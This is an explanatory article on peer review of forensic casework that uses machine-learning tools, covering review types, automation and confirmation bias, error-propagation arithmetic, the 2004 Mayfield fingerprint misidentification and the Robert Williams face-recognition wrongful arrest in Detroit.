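# Peer review in machine-learning-based forensic analysis: checking each step to reduce error

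## Machine learning in a forensic examination, and the kinds of review

Forensic examiners analyse traces such as fingerprints, bullets, recordings and computer files, and tell investigators and courts what those traces mean. Many now use machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Laboratories use it to search databases, compare marks, flag manipulated media and sort seized data. Hefetz (2025), in *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, describes less familiar uses, such as predicting how many people contributed to a mixed DNA sample.

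The software and the people who operate it both make mistakes. One safeguard is peer review, in which another competent examiner checks a colleague's casework. (This is different from the peer review of journal manuscripts.) Where software did part of the work, the reviewer has to check that part too. This is often the difficult part, because a program may show its result without the steps that led to it.

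### One photograph, seven steps

Suppose police seize a phone, and a court will want to know whether somebody altered a photograph on it. The laboratory has a detector, which is software that takes an item of evidence and outputs a score or a label, here "manipulated" or "not manipulated". The steps of the examination are much the same for a fingerprint or a bullet.

The first step is acquisition, in which the examiner copies the phone's storage. *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results* (2018), a guide from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), lists incompleteness among the main errors of forensic tools. For instance, a copying tool may underreport the size of a drive and so copy only part of it. To detect this, a reviewer needs the tool's log and the device's true capacity. A hash value (a short code that software computes from a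 file's contents, and that changes when the contents change) will not reveal the gap, because it only shows that the copy has not changed since it was made. Different hashes also don't necessarily mean that a tool is in error, since SWGDE notes that two tools may skip different stretches around a damaged sector and so produce different copies of the same drive.

The next step is preprocessing, in which the software converts the photograph into a form that the model accepts, usually a fixed size. Shrinking a large picture can smooth away the fine traces that an edit left behind. The reviewer needs the conversion settings and the file from both before and after conversion, because the shrunken version alone does not show what was lost.

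The next step is feature extraction. A feature is a measured property of the evidence that a model uses as input, such as the noise in one region of a picture. A typical error at this step is to attach a correct value to the wrong item. SWGDE gives the example of a tool that misreads a browser's history file. The tool reports 75 searches for "how to murder your wife" when the user made only one, and the count of 75 belonged to the next entry, "history of Rome". A reviewer who has only the tool's table will see nothing odd in its format, but one who also has the raw history file can easily see the error. Many image models learn their own features, which do not correspond to anything a person could name. For these models, the nearest substitute for the raw file is an explanation plot, which shows which inputs or image regions pushed the model towards its output.

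The model then computes a score, say 0.91. Perhaps it learned from photographs taken with a few older phones, and it scores a new phone's automatic sharpening as editing. Every document in the case file may still look in order. The reviewer needs a record from outside the case of how the model performed on photographs of known history from comparable phones. Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, call for this kind of test, with samples that have known answers, resemble casework in type, quality and condition, and are distinct from the training samples.

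The threshold is the cut-off above which the laboratory reads a score as a positive result. With a threshold of 0.90, the laboratory would call our photograph "manipulated" but not one that scored 0.89, though the two scores hardly differ. A reviewer checks whether the developers tuned the threshold on material unlike the evidence, and whether anyone changed it after seeing the score. The reviewer would want the raw score, the threshold, the date the laboratory set it, and the rates of false positives and false negatives at that threshold. A false positive is a reported trace that does not exist, and a false negative is a real trace that the detector misses.

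Interpretation requires the examiner's judgement. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), the international standard vocabulary, separates observations, which analysis yields, from opinions, which an examiner reaches by interpreting them. A detector's score is an observation. The chance that a flagged photograph is altered depends on how common alteration is, as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time, and 100 of 10,000 photographs are altered. It flags 95 of those and 495 of the 9,900 unaltered ones, so only about 16% of the flagged photographs are altered, not 95%. Even when a "manipulated" result is correct, the change might be only a filter. The reviewer needs the examiner's reasoning in writing, including the other explanations that the examiner considered.

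The last step to check is the report. It may call the picture a fake when the notes record only "some support" for alteration. This discrepancy is easy to notice, but only if the reviewer reads the report and the notes together.

Review depends on records, because without them a reviewer has to ask the first examiner what happened at a given step, and so relies on the person under review. *A review of quality procedures in the UK forensic sciences*, by Page, Horsman and colleagues, quotes the UK regulator's 2017 Codes, which require that another practitioner be able to follow the work, the interpretations and the inferences "in the absence of the original practitioner". It found that compliance among fingerprint examiners varied. The regulator has since moved to a statutory code, whose second version took effect in October 2025.

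### What each kind of review can reach

Sources name these checks differently. The 2025 ISO vocabulary lists "peer review" as a deprecated name for technical review, according to *Technical Review*, an entry in the lexicon of the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), which works on forensic standards in the United States. SWGDE writes "technical/peer review". Page and colleagues use "peer review" for the checking of reports and distinguish it from verification. It seems best to use "peer review" for any check of one examiner's casework by another, and the narrower names to specify what the second examiner does.

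An administrative check is the lightest kind of review. ISO describes it as an evaluation of the records for editorial correctness and consistency with the provider's administrative policies. It would catch a wrong case number on our photograph but not a wrong score.

In a technical review, a colleague reads the notes, methods and report, without repeating the examination, to check whether the opinions have an appropriate and sufficient basis. This could expose the moved threshold or the overstated report, but it could expose the badly trained model only if the file contained the validation record and the reviewer thought to check whether that record included phones like this one.

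Verification goes further because a second examiner examines the evidence behind the finding. OSAC's definition of *verification (phase of examination process)* requires this examination to be "independent", but a note explains that the word means autonomous, and not necessarily without knowledge of the earlier conclusion. A laboratory can therefore truthfully call a verification independent even if the second examiner knew the earlier conclusion from the start.

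Blind verification closes that gap. Under OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendation for Verification in Friction Ridge Examination* (friction ridges are the lines on fingers and palms), the second examiner doesn't know the first examiner's decisions and conclusions or the observed data behind them. Even giving the second examiner a picture on which a colleague has circled the suspicious region breaks the last condition.

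A re-examination is a complete second analysis by an examiner new to the case, starting from the item itself. It is the only one of these checks that routinely covers acquisition and preprocessing, and it can take as much work as the original analysis. It suits digital evidence better than a small blood sample, which the first analysis may use up. SWGDE observes that most digital processes leave the evidence intact, so examiners can repeat them on copies they have shown to be identical to the original.

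Blinding is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and weigh evidence in favour of a conclusion already held. A second examiner who has read "manipulated" in a colleague's notes will look for manipulation. Hefetz describes blind verification as a way to stop one examiner's conclusion from influencing another's. How much it improves on open verification is not well settled, and OSAC (2025) still listed the comparison as a research need in September 2025.

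Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's output in place of one's own examination. Hefetz, adapting a scheme by Dror and Mnookin, distinguishes between giving routine tasks to a machine, working out an interpretation with it, and "subservient use", in which people defer to the output and stop scrutinizing it. Subservient use is essentially automation bias. Ordinary blind verification does not remove this bias, because the second examiner may not know the first examiner's conclusion but still see the detector's score of 0.91. Both examiners have then relied on the same number. To test the examiners' own reading of the photograph, the laboratory has to hide the score as well.

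People can also trust an algorithm too little. In the psychological experiments that Swofford and Champod review, participants who saw an algorithm err lost confidence in it, even when they had watched it outperform a human forecaster. Forensic practitioners who received statistical output tended to disregard it in favour of their own judgement. A reviewer can therefore introduce an error by overruling a correct score.

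### Why a second run proves little

A second opinion is most useful when the two opinions can fail independently, so SWGDE's distinction between random and systematic error is important here. Random error comes from natural variation and imperfect measurement. It differs from one attempt to the next, so repetition exposes it and an error rate describes it. Systematic error has a definite cause and occurs whenever some condition holds. SWGDE's example is a badly written hashing program that gives the same hash to every file beginning with a dollar sign. Because a software bug is a flaw of logic, the same input will almost always produce the same wrong output.

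SWGDE wrote this about bugs, not about trained models, but the point carries over. Once training has ended, a typical detector is a fixed calculation. Its false positive rate may be 5% across a large collection of photographs, and it is natural to picture a small chance of bad luck each time somebody presses the button. For any one photograph there is no such chance. The model that scored the sharpened picture at 0.91 on Monday will score it at 0.91 on Tuesday, whoever runs it. A second person who reruns the same faulty model gets the same wrong answer, and the case file now contains two signatures under it. (Some models include a random element, and their outputs vary from run to run. An error that they learned in training will still tend to recur.)

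The rerun would catch a wrong file or a mistyped setting, but to catch a fault in the model, the reviewer needs a method that does not share that fault. SWGDE recommends using a second method for this purpose, such as examining the files manually or using another tool that works differently. Two detectors from different companies may still share a fault if both were trained on the same public collection of images.

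Testing on known data is the other remedy. SWGDE gives a hypothetical example in which a laboratory writes a tool to recover the names of files that a suspect has wiped. The laboratory deletes 100 files on a test system and runs the tool, which lists 75 of the names and no false ones. It concludes that it can use the tool to find names but cannot claim that the list is complete. A colleague then tries the tool on a similar system and gets consistent results. The laboratory could tell that a quarter of the names were missing because it knew which files it had deleted. In real casework, where nobody knows the true total, a colleague's agreement would not have revealed the gap. The colleague also understood how the tool worked and could therefore judge that errors in its implementation were unlikely, but this was possible because the technique was simple. A colleague could not check a neural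 network with millions of adjustable numbers in the same way.

### How much error survives

Let p be the probability of an error at a given step, and c the probability that a check catches the error if there is one. An error then occurs and survives the check with probability p(1 − c). Over several steps, the probability that at least one error survives is 1 minus the product of the terms 1 − p(1 − c), one for each step.

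If each of the five steps from acquisition to threshold had a 2% chance of error, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance of at least one error without checks would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If a check at every step caught 80% of the errors, the chance of an uncaught error at each step would be 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%, and the total would fall to 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%.

The calculation makes two unsafe assumptions. It assumes that errors at different steps are independent of one another, as are the checks, and that checks introduce no errors of their own. If a reviewer checks the scoring step only by rerunning the model, and all the errors there are systematic, the rerun catches none of them and c is zero at that step. This one ineffective check out of five nearly doubles the total residual error, to 1 − 0.98 × 0.996⁴, or about 3.6%. Having a third person rerun the model would not reduce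 it, but a third person using a separate method with the same 80% catch rate would cut the error at that step to 0.4%.

Checking every step leaves fewer errors than checking only the finished report if c is sufficiently higher when the reviewer can see the intermediate results. A single check of the finished report that caught 80% of faulty cases would leave 9.6% × 0.2, or 1.9%, which is marginally better than five separate checks. If the reader of a finished report caught only 40% of faulty cases, 5.8% would remain. In the browser history example, seeing the intermediate results clearly does raise c. The benefit of checking each step therefore depends on c, which has to be measured and can differ between false positives and false negatives, as it does in fingerprint work.

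### How far the software decides

The checks a reviewer has to make also depend on how much of the conclusion came from the software. Swofford and Champod propose six levels of software involvement, modeled on the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. They wrote the scale with pattern evidence such as fingerprints in mind.

| Level | What the examiner does | When the algorithm runs | Basis of the conclusion |
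|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No algorithm | Forms an opinion unaided | Never | Expert opinion |
| 1: Algorithm assistance | Forms an opinion first | Afterwards, if the examiner wishes | Expert opinion |
| 2: Algorithm quality control | Forms an opinion first | Afterwards, always | Expert opinion, with the algorithm's support |
| 3: Algorithm informed evaluation | Forms an opinion with the output in view | Before the opinion, always | Algorithm output, with the examiner's support |
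| 4: Algorithm dominated evaluation | Oversees the procedure, forms no opinion | As the evaluation itself | Algorithm output |
| 5: Algorithm only | Nothing | Without oversight | Algorithm output |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the examiner commits to an opinion before seeing the output, so the algorithm serves as a check on the examiner and automation bias has little influence. From Level 3, the examiner sees the output first, which provides more information but also a number to defer to. Every level where both the examiner and the algorithm contribute to the conclusion needs a way to handle disagreements between them. At Level 1 the examiner may ignore the algorithm, which Swofford and Champod consider that level's main weakness. At Levels 2 and 3, written procedures govern disagreements.

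A common aim in the field is for software to inform the decision rather than make it. Levels 1 and 2 fit this aim well, and Level 3 fits it only loosely. Whether the examiner should have the final say is disputed, though practitioners seem more willing to accept an algorithm that supplements their judgement than one that replaces it.

The levels assume an algorithm that is ready for use. Swofford and Champod want education, training, protocols, validation, verification, competency tests and continued monitoring in place first. By "verification" they mean a laboratory testing the system under its own conditions, not a second examiner reviewing the evidence. Bollé, Casey and Jacquet proposed three evaluations for the output in a particular case, which Bollé summarises in *Evaluating Results from Automated Systems in Forensic Science*. The performance evaluation checks whether the system is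 fit for this question and this data. For the photograph, that means checking whether anyone had tested the detector on pictures from such phones. The understandability evaluation checks whether the user understands what the output means, which here means whether the examiner knows what 0.91 measures. The forensic evaluation determines what conclusion follows from the output, which here depends on whether alteration explains the score better than sharpening does.

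Bollé points out that all three evaluations are currently left to the user, who may perform them badly or not at all without the necessary expertise. He proposes that the systems support the evaluations, so that some critical evaluation happens every time. This should reduce omissions, but it is less clear that it would reduce systematic error, because a program's assessment of its own fitness may be affected by the same flaw that made its score wrong.

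The six-level scale also doesn't account for how automated fingerprint searching shapes a comparison before the examiner has formed an opinion. Swofford and Champod place such searching at Level 0, reasoning that the software only retrieves prints and the examiner does all the evaluating. But the search returns a candidate list, which is a ranked list of possible matches, and the examiner compares only the prints on that list.

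## Fingerprint searches: the Mayfield error and blind verification

A fingerprint search starts with a mark that somebody left by accident, usually smudged or incomplete. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes the usual procedure. An AFIS, or automated fingerprint identification system, is a fingerprint database and its search software. An examiner first decides whether the mark is good enough to search. The examiner or the software then records its minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and the software searches the database for prints with a similar arrangement of minutiae. It returns a list of candidates, typically 10 to 20 prints, which the examiner compares with the mark by eye.

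If the person who left the mark is not in the database, every print on the list comes from someone else. The closest one can still look very much like the mark, because the software has picked it out of millions. Examiners call such a print a close non-match, and Gibb and Riemen warn that examiners see more of them as databases grow.

In 2004, the FBI accused an innocent man because his fingerprint closely resembled another person's. The FBI's database, IAFIS, held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people at the time. The search algorithm predates today's learned matchers, and an examiner chose by hand the features it searched for, so the case is not evidence about how accurate learned matchers are. But the danger came from selecting the most similar print among millions, and a better matcher will presumably be at least as good at finding similar prints.

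### From the candidate list to an arrest

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a blue plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations, and the bag had two usable fingerprints on it. They sent images of the prints to the FBI through Interpol. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG), which investigates the department's own agencies, later reconstructed how the FBI handled them.

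The first images had low resolution and no scale. Searches with them produced no identification, and Michael Wieners, the head of one of the FBI's fingerprint units, asked Spain for better ones. This check on the input worked. Terry Green, a supervisor, then marked seven features on one of the new images and searched three databases. On 16 March he began to think he had a match with the fourth-ranked of 20 candidates from the criminal file. He knew only the candidate's identification number and that the print came from a left index finger. He showed the pair to Wieners, who said it looked good. Green declared an identification and, as was normal in the unit, did not compare the remaining candidates. He then looked up the name and found that it was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file because of a teenage arrest on a charge that did not lead to a conviction.

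The resemblance Green saw was real. Ten features of the mark had counterparts on Mayfield's finger, in similar positions and with consistent numbers of ridges between them. But the Justice Department OIG concluded that the examiners had reasoned backwards, "finding" additional features in the blurred parts of the mark because Mayfield's clear print suggested them, which is a form of confirmation bias. Green eventually charted 15 similarities, five of which had no counterpart on the finger that had actually left the mark. He had also changed his reading of five of the seven features he marked before the search, and in four of those five cases his first reading was correct.

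The upper left part of the mark also did not match Mayfield's print at all. Under the FBI's rule, a single difference without a valid explanation rules out an identification. Green decided that this part came from a separate touch, perhaps by another finger or another person. Wieners accepted this explanation but later admitted that the area had bothered him from the beginning. The OIG found the evidence for a second touch contradictory at best, because the ridges continued consistently across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides.

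FBI policy required a second examiner to verify every identification. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience who worked for the unit on contract. Massey knew that a colleague had already identified Mayfield. He waited for the original inked prints, compared them with the mark, and agreed with the identification on 19 March. The laboratory did not require him to write down which features had persuaded him, and he declined to speak to the OIG, so his reasoning is unknown.

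At least two other examiners looked at the prints informally. Both noticed differences as well as similarities, and both said they had too little time to finish. Green had shown the prints to one of them because he was proud of the identification. That examiner did not believe the separate-touch explanation, and he may have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. Someone in the laboratory therefore had the right objection within days, but he had no duty to report it.

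On 20 March another unit chief carried out what the laboratory called a "peer review" and an "administrative review" of Green's report. These established that the report had the proper format and required contents but did not test the identification, so both were administrative checks in the ISO vocabulary. Even a more demanding reader could have done little to test the identification from the report, because it did not describe the features on which the identification rested.

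On 22 March the Spanish police had told the FBI that an American was an odd fit with their other suspects, who were local Moroccans. They then compared the prints themselves and reported a negative result on 13 April. Green and Wieners reviewed their own work, and by 15 April the FBI laboratory had declared itself "absolutely confident" without asking why the Spanish disagreed. The reason, which emerged later, was a mismatch in the same upper left corner. Both laboratories had seen it, but only the Spanish one treated it as a reason to reject the match.

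Wieners flew to Madrid and presented the FBI's case on 21 April. He left expecting the Spanish to agree eventually, but two Spanish officials at the meeting said they had admired the presentation and promised only to look again. Three Spanish teams did so and found seven similarities, along with differences they could not reconcile.

By early May journalists were asking about an American suspect, and the FBI feared that Mayfield would flee. It had watched him for weeks and found nothing else to connect him with Madrid. On 6 May it arrested him as a material witness, a person whom a court may detain to secure testimony. On 19 May a court-appointed expert, Kenneth Moses, testified that the mark was Mayfield's. The same day the Spanish police told the FBI that they had identified somebody else, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud. The print of his right middle finger matched the mark, including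 the upper left corner. Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, so Green would not have found him even if he had finished comparing the list.

Mayfield left jail on 20 May, after two weeks, but the laboratory did not withdraw its identification until 24 May. Some of its examiners still believed the mark was Mayfield's, some thought it was Daoud's, and others suspected two overlapping prints. Wieners quickly came to think it was Daoud's but kept this to himself because he no longer trusted his own objectivity. He asked Stephen Meagher, a unit chief who had played no part in the case, to examine the prints. Meagher worked overnight and declared the mark of no value for identification. In June, after another visit to Madrid, he identified it as Daoud's.

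The FBI's *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case* (2004), issued on the day of the withdrawal, attributed the error to an image of substandard quality. The OIG rejected this explanation because the image had been good enough for an examiner to avoid the error, and the OIG's consultants thought an examiner could have identified Daoud from it.

### Where a different review could have stopped the error

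A review of the search would have found nothing wrong, because the software returned the prints most similar to the mark, as it was built to do. The search still matters for the next step, because a resemblance found by searching 47 million people's prints deserves less weight than the same resemblance to a suspect whom detectives found in some other way. Ken Smith, an examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications, recalled 25 to 30 of them, and all but one had started with an automated search. His count is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many correct identifications started the same way, but it suggests that identifications that start with an automated search need the closest checking.

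The comparison stage offered the first real opportunity to catch the error. By 22 March the laboratory had both the seven features Green marked before he saw any candidate and the chart he drew up after he settled on Mayfield. A technical reviewer who compared them would have seen that most of the original features had changed, and that every change improved the fit with Mayfield's print. This check takes little time, but it was nobody's job. The features marked for a search are also an incomplete record, because examiners need not mark everything they see. The OIG recommended that examiners document what they see in a mark before they look at any known print, so that a reviewer can ask about every later change.

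It is unclear whether blind verification would have stopped the error. Some members of an international panel that the FBI convened after the case called the verification "tainted" because Massey knew the first conclusion. The OIG did not find compelling evidence that this had mattered, partly because Moses, who had no FBI colleague to offend, reached the same result.

This argument seems weak. Moses was independent of the laboratory, but his review wasn't blind, because he knew what the FBI had concluded. In later talks he described how eight matching features had moved him towards agreeing with it. His mistake is good evidence that the error didn't require office politics, but not evidence of what an examiner would have decided without knowing the FBI's answer.

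Blind verification in March would probably have improved the odds of catching the error, but one case is not enough to tell by how much. A blind verifier would still have faced the ten features that really did correspond. The Spanish examiners knew the FBI's conclusion and still rejected it, though they had the advantage of working in another laboratory with different habits. They gave no weight to the tiny details, such as pores, that had helped persuade the FBI, and none of those details turned out to correspond to Daoud's finger.

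The plainest missed opportunity came on 13 April. Another laboratory had disagreed, and the FBI responded by having the same people look at the same prints again. The OIG thought that the laboratory should have found out the whole basis of the disagreement before recommitting itself, and should have given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position. That would have been a re-examination. The new examiner would have needed protection from more than Green's conclusion. By April the unit had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners conceded that with a less suspicious-looking person the laboratory might have been more sceptical and caught the mistake. (The examiners had known none of this in March, when they made and verified the identification.)

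The laboratory later announced reforms that, according to the Justice Department OIG, included blind verification with decoy non-matches. The decoys are essential because a verifier who is asked to check only identifications can infer the first examiner's conclusion from the request, even if a clerk has carefully removed the notes. A verifier who knows that some of the pairs are deliberate lookalikes from different people can't draw that inference. Decoys also let the laboratory measure how often its verifiers accept a false match, which it otherwise couldn't do. The OIG addressed blind verification in its 18 recommendations to the FBI, which it later followed up.

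Examiners also reveal information in less formal ways. In Gibb and Riemen's example, a first examiner hands over a case with the remark that it is an easy identification, or mentions having promised the detective a result before lunch. Rank also has an influence. The second examiner is often the more senior, but a junior one may hesitate to contradict a respected colleague. Wieners understandably picked Massey for his skill and long experience, but Gibb and Riemen cite research showing that more years in the job do not necessarily mean better performance. In March, the unit lacked an examiner who had enough time, was required to write down a conclusion, and did not know Green's conclusion.

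### The order of the candidate list

Some of the panel's experts suspected that the FBI's examiners had trusted the search software too much. The OIG disagreed, because IAFIS had returned a list of candidates rather than a single name, the examiners knew that most searches lead to no identification, and Green had searched at least seven other marks from Madrid without identifying anybody. These are fair reasons to doubt that the examiners trusted the software blindly, but they don't rule out a subtler form of automation bias, in which examiners do reject candidates but judge those near the top of the list more leniently.

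Itiel Dror, a cognitive scientist, and his colleagues designed an experiment to detect this. They ran real searches, then put the results in random order before giving the lists to fingerprint examiners. The examiners had reason to think that the software had judged the first print most similar, but it was first by chance. According to the summary in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), examiners spent more time on the print at the top of the list and more often identified it as the source of the mark, whether or not it was.

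This result is persuasive because the order of the list was randomised. In ordinary casework, examiners identify the top print more often partly because it is more often the true source, and case files can't separate this cause from the effect of examiners' expectations. In a shuffled list, a print's position carries no information about whether it matches, so any effect of position must come from the examiner's expectations. Those expectations may lead an examiner to accept a close non-match at the top of the list, or to give too little attention to the true source further down.

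Stewart and Kukucka note that some examiners want laboratories to remove the scores and shuffle every candidate list. The objection is that the software's order is usually informative, and an examiner who cannot see it has to spend as much effort on the twentieth candidate as on the first. A laboratory might accept the extra work for serious cases, or have examiners record a decision on every candidate before they see the ranking. It could at least keep the rank and score from the verifier, so that the two examiners do not start with the same hint.

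Shuffling the candidate list would probably not have prevented the Mayfield error. Mayfield's print was fourth, below three candidates that Green did not identify, and it would still have been on the list after shuffling. Shuffling removes the influence of the ranking, but it does not remove close non-matches from the list.

### How often a second examiner would disagree

Mayfield's case is famous because so many people made the same mistake. To measure how often examiners make such mistakes, researchers need pairs of prints whose true origin they know. Bradford Ulery, Austin Hicklin and their colleagues published a large test of this kind in 2011, in which 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs from a pool of 744. Each pair consisted of one mark and one clear print, which came from the same finger in mated pairs and from different fingers in non-mated pairs. The researchers made the non-mated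 pairs deliberately hard by taking them from difficult comparisons that IAFIS searches had produced, so they were the sort of lookalike that had fooled Green. If examiners thought a mark was worth comparing, they chose between an identification, an exclusion (the mark did not come from that finger) and an inconclusive result.

False exclusions were far more common than false identifications. Examiners made a false identification in 0.1% of comparisons of non-mated pairs, counting only marks they had judged good enough to identify somebody. They wrongly excluded the true source in 7.5% of comparisons of mated pairs, and 85% of examiners did so at least once.

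Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, then tested whether examiners would repeat their own decisions. About seven months after the first test, 72 of the examiners each judged 25 pairs that they had already seen, without being told so. They repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the decisions that changed became inconclusive. Consistency was clearly lower on comparisons that the examiners themselves had rated as difficult. A laboratory that cannot check everything twice can therefore use the first examiner's difficulty ratings to identify where a second opinion is most likely to differ.

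Stewart and Kukucka describe an older experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Some of that 17% may well be ordinary inconsistency, because examiners in the retest changed their decisions on 10% of mated pairs and about 14% of non-mated ones without being given any such story. The prints and the examiners were different, so subtracting one figure from the other would not isolate the effect of the misleading story.

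For peer review, the most important result concerns the false negatives. The 72 examiners had wrongly excluded the true source in 8.8% of their mated comparisons on the first test, which made them somewhat worse than the other participants, at 6.4%. When they saw those pairs again, they did not repeat 69.9% of the errors. An independent second examiner would have done better still, disagreeing with an estimated 81% of them. With these figures, the formula for surviving error gives:

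8.8% × (1 − 0.81) = 8.8% × 0.19 ≈ 1.7%

Out of 1,000 comparisons of matching prints, the first examiner would wrongly exclude 88. A blind second examiner would dispute about 71 of these, leaving about 17 uncorrected. If the first examiner repeated the work months later, about 26 would remain, so a different examiner catches more of these errors than the same examiner does after a long break. With the whole group's 7.5% error rate and the same catch rate, about 1.4% of matching prints would still be wrongly excluded after blind verification.

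This calculation is a best case. It assumes that somebody checks every exclusion, but in 2004 the FBI required verification only of identifications. If nobody checks exclusions, all 88 errors remain. The calculation also assumes that a disagreement leads to a correction. The second examiner may only find the comparison inconclusive, and the laboratory must then work out who is right, perhaps with a third examiner. Second examiners will also wrongly exclude some prints that the first examiner identified correctly, and the laboratory must resolve those disputes correctly too.

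Another assumption is that the second examiner works alone. In the test, examiners did not know each other's answers and had no waiting detective or senior colleague's reputation to consider. An examiner who reads "exclusion" in the file before starting might dispute far fewer than 81% of the errors. The fingerprint tests did not measure that reduction, though researchers have studied firearms verifiers who knew the first examiner's answer.

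A third examiner is likely to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors than the second did, because the errors clustered. All of the false negatives fell on about half of the mated pairs, so the errors that survive a second examiner will tend to involve prints that mislead most people. A laboratory therefore cannot multiply by 0.19 again for each additional examiner, which would put the residual error rate at about 0.3% after a third.

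The results for false positives look better but rest on much less evidence. In the first test, no two examiners made a false identification on the same pair. The researchers were able to retest only four of these errors with the examiners who had made them, and none recurred. That is encouraging, but even if examiners repeated a third of their false positives, there would be a one in five chance of seeing no repeats among four. A residual rate calculated from so few cases would mean very little.

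Even so, no two examiners in the test made the same false identification, working separately on difficult lookalikes from the same database. In the Mayfield case in 2004, three FBI examiners and a court's expert all accepted the same false match, and everyone after Green knew that somebody had already accepted it. The Mayfield pair may have been closer than anything in the test's pool of 744, close enough to deceive many examiners whatever they knew. Each examiner may also have made the next one's mistake more likely. Both explanations could be true, and no one can now rerun the case to find out how much each contributed. A laboratory can act only on the second, by deciding what its verifiers know.

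## Face recognition searches: wrongful arrests and two-person confirmation

A face search works much like a fingerprint search. The investigator starts with an image of an unknown person, called the probe, often a frame from a security camera. The software finds the face and uses a neural network to convert it into a template, a list of numbers that encodes the face's structure. The network's developers trained it on photographs of known people, so that two pictures should give similar numbers if they show the same person and dissimilar numbers if they don't.

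The software then compares this template with stored templates of mugshots, driving licence photographs or other pictures. It gives each comparison a similarity score and returns a list of candidates, highest scores first. Some systems misleadingly label this number a "confidence score". A score of 98 means that the two templates are close on that product's scale, not that there is a 98% chance that the candidate is the person in the probe. As with fingerprints, the list has a top candidate even when the person sought is not in the database.

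A human examiner compares the faces and either chooses a candidate or reports that there is none. Police call the chosen candidate an investigative lead, meaning somebody to investigate, not somebody they have identified. The choice is difficult, and Stewart and Kukucka cite tests in which professional face examiners made errors about 30% of the time on simulated searches, even with clearer images than investigators usually have.

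Some of the software's errors are systematic. A study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that false positive rates differed between countries by as much as a factor of 100, and were highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. A second examiner who looks only at the software's list of candidates is exposed to the same errors.

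### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. He was inside for two minutes, wearing a baseball cap, with his back to the cameras most of the time. Fifteen months later the police arrested Robert Williams, who had not been there. These details come mainly from the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which Williams's lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Michigan filed in his lawsuit against the city. They are one side's allegations, though the police chief had publicly conceded some of the main ones, including that the probe (the image used for the search) was blurry and the investigation "sloppy".

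In March 2019 a detective picked a frame from the video and sent it to the department's Crime Intelligence Unit, which forwarded it to the Michigan State Police. Three days later the State Police returned Williams as an investigative lead. Their report paired the dark, low-resolution frame with his expired driving licence photograph. The state also held a newer licence photograph of him, which the search had not returned as a likely match. The missing match gave a reviewer good reason to question the lead, though it did not prove the lead false, because age, pose and lighting all affect the score. The report left out the score and the other candidates, and nobody in Detroit asked for them.

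Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time. In April 2019 the intelligence unit adopted a procedure that required a second "authorized, trained examiner" to review a possible lead before the unit released it. Williams's lawyers argue in one passage of the complaint that the procedure required a review of his lead, and in another that it did not cover leads from the State Police. Either way, nobody in the Detroit department reviewed the lead.

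Another detective, Donald Bussa, took over the case in May. A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Bussa could not get any of the shop's staff to view a photo lineup, so he asked a security contractor who had only watched the video. One of Bussa's colleagues told her that face recognition had already produced a match. She then compared a still from the video with six photographs and picked Williams while Bussa stood a few feet away.

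In practice this was closer to an open verification than to the witness confirmation it appeared to be on paper. The contractor had no training, used the same poor image as the software, and knew that the software had found someone. Bussa requested an arrest warrant that day. He wrote that face recognition had come back with a "hit", and did not mention that the contractor had never seen the thief in person. The sergeant who approved the request worked in timekeeping and had no experience of investigations.

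The police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. When officers showed him the still, he held it up beside his face, and they realised he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

The State Police report carried a prominent warning that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. Such warnings seem to have little effect on their own. In a letter about police policy, the ACLU of Maryland noted that in most of the known wrongful arrests of this kind, the police had received a similar warning and made the arrest anyway.

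### Detroit's rule on a second examiner

In September 2019 the department adopted Manual Directive 307.5, which required two levels of peer review before the unit released a lead. A magistrate had authorised the warrant for Williams less than a month earlier. The directive did not require anyone to recheck old leads or outstanding warrants, so the Williams warrant stayed active until the police acted on it in January.

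James Craig, the police chief at the time, later said he was convinced the arrest would not have happened if the department had adopted the directive sooner. He was probably right, but this is little evidence for peer review, because the directive also limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions. The unit would have turned down a search for a shoplifter before there was any lead to review.

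The city settled the lawsuit in June 2024 and agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). It did not admit liability. The settlement, an exhibit to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), contains a revised directive that sets out the steps of a search:

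- The examiner first describes the quality of the probe, and rejects the request if the image is unsuitable.
- An examiner who finds a lead "must corroborate this lead with at least one other examiner" and a supervisor from the unit. All three sign.
- The unit's report must show the probe before and after any enhancement, and list anything in it that makes the result less reliable.
- The report must also give the date of the matching photograph, the number of other photographs of the same person in the database, and their dates.

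The last requirement would have drawn attention to the second licence photograph in the Williams case. It gives a technical reviewer something definite to check, unlike a name and picture alone.

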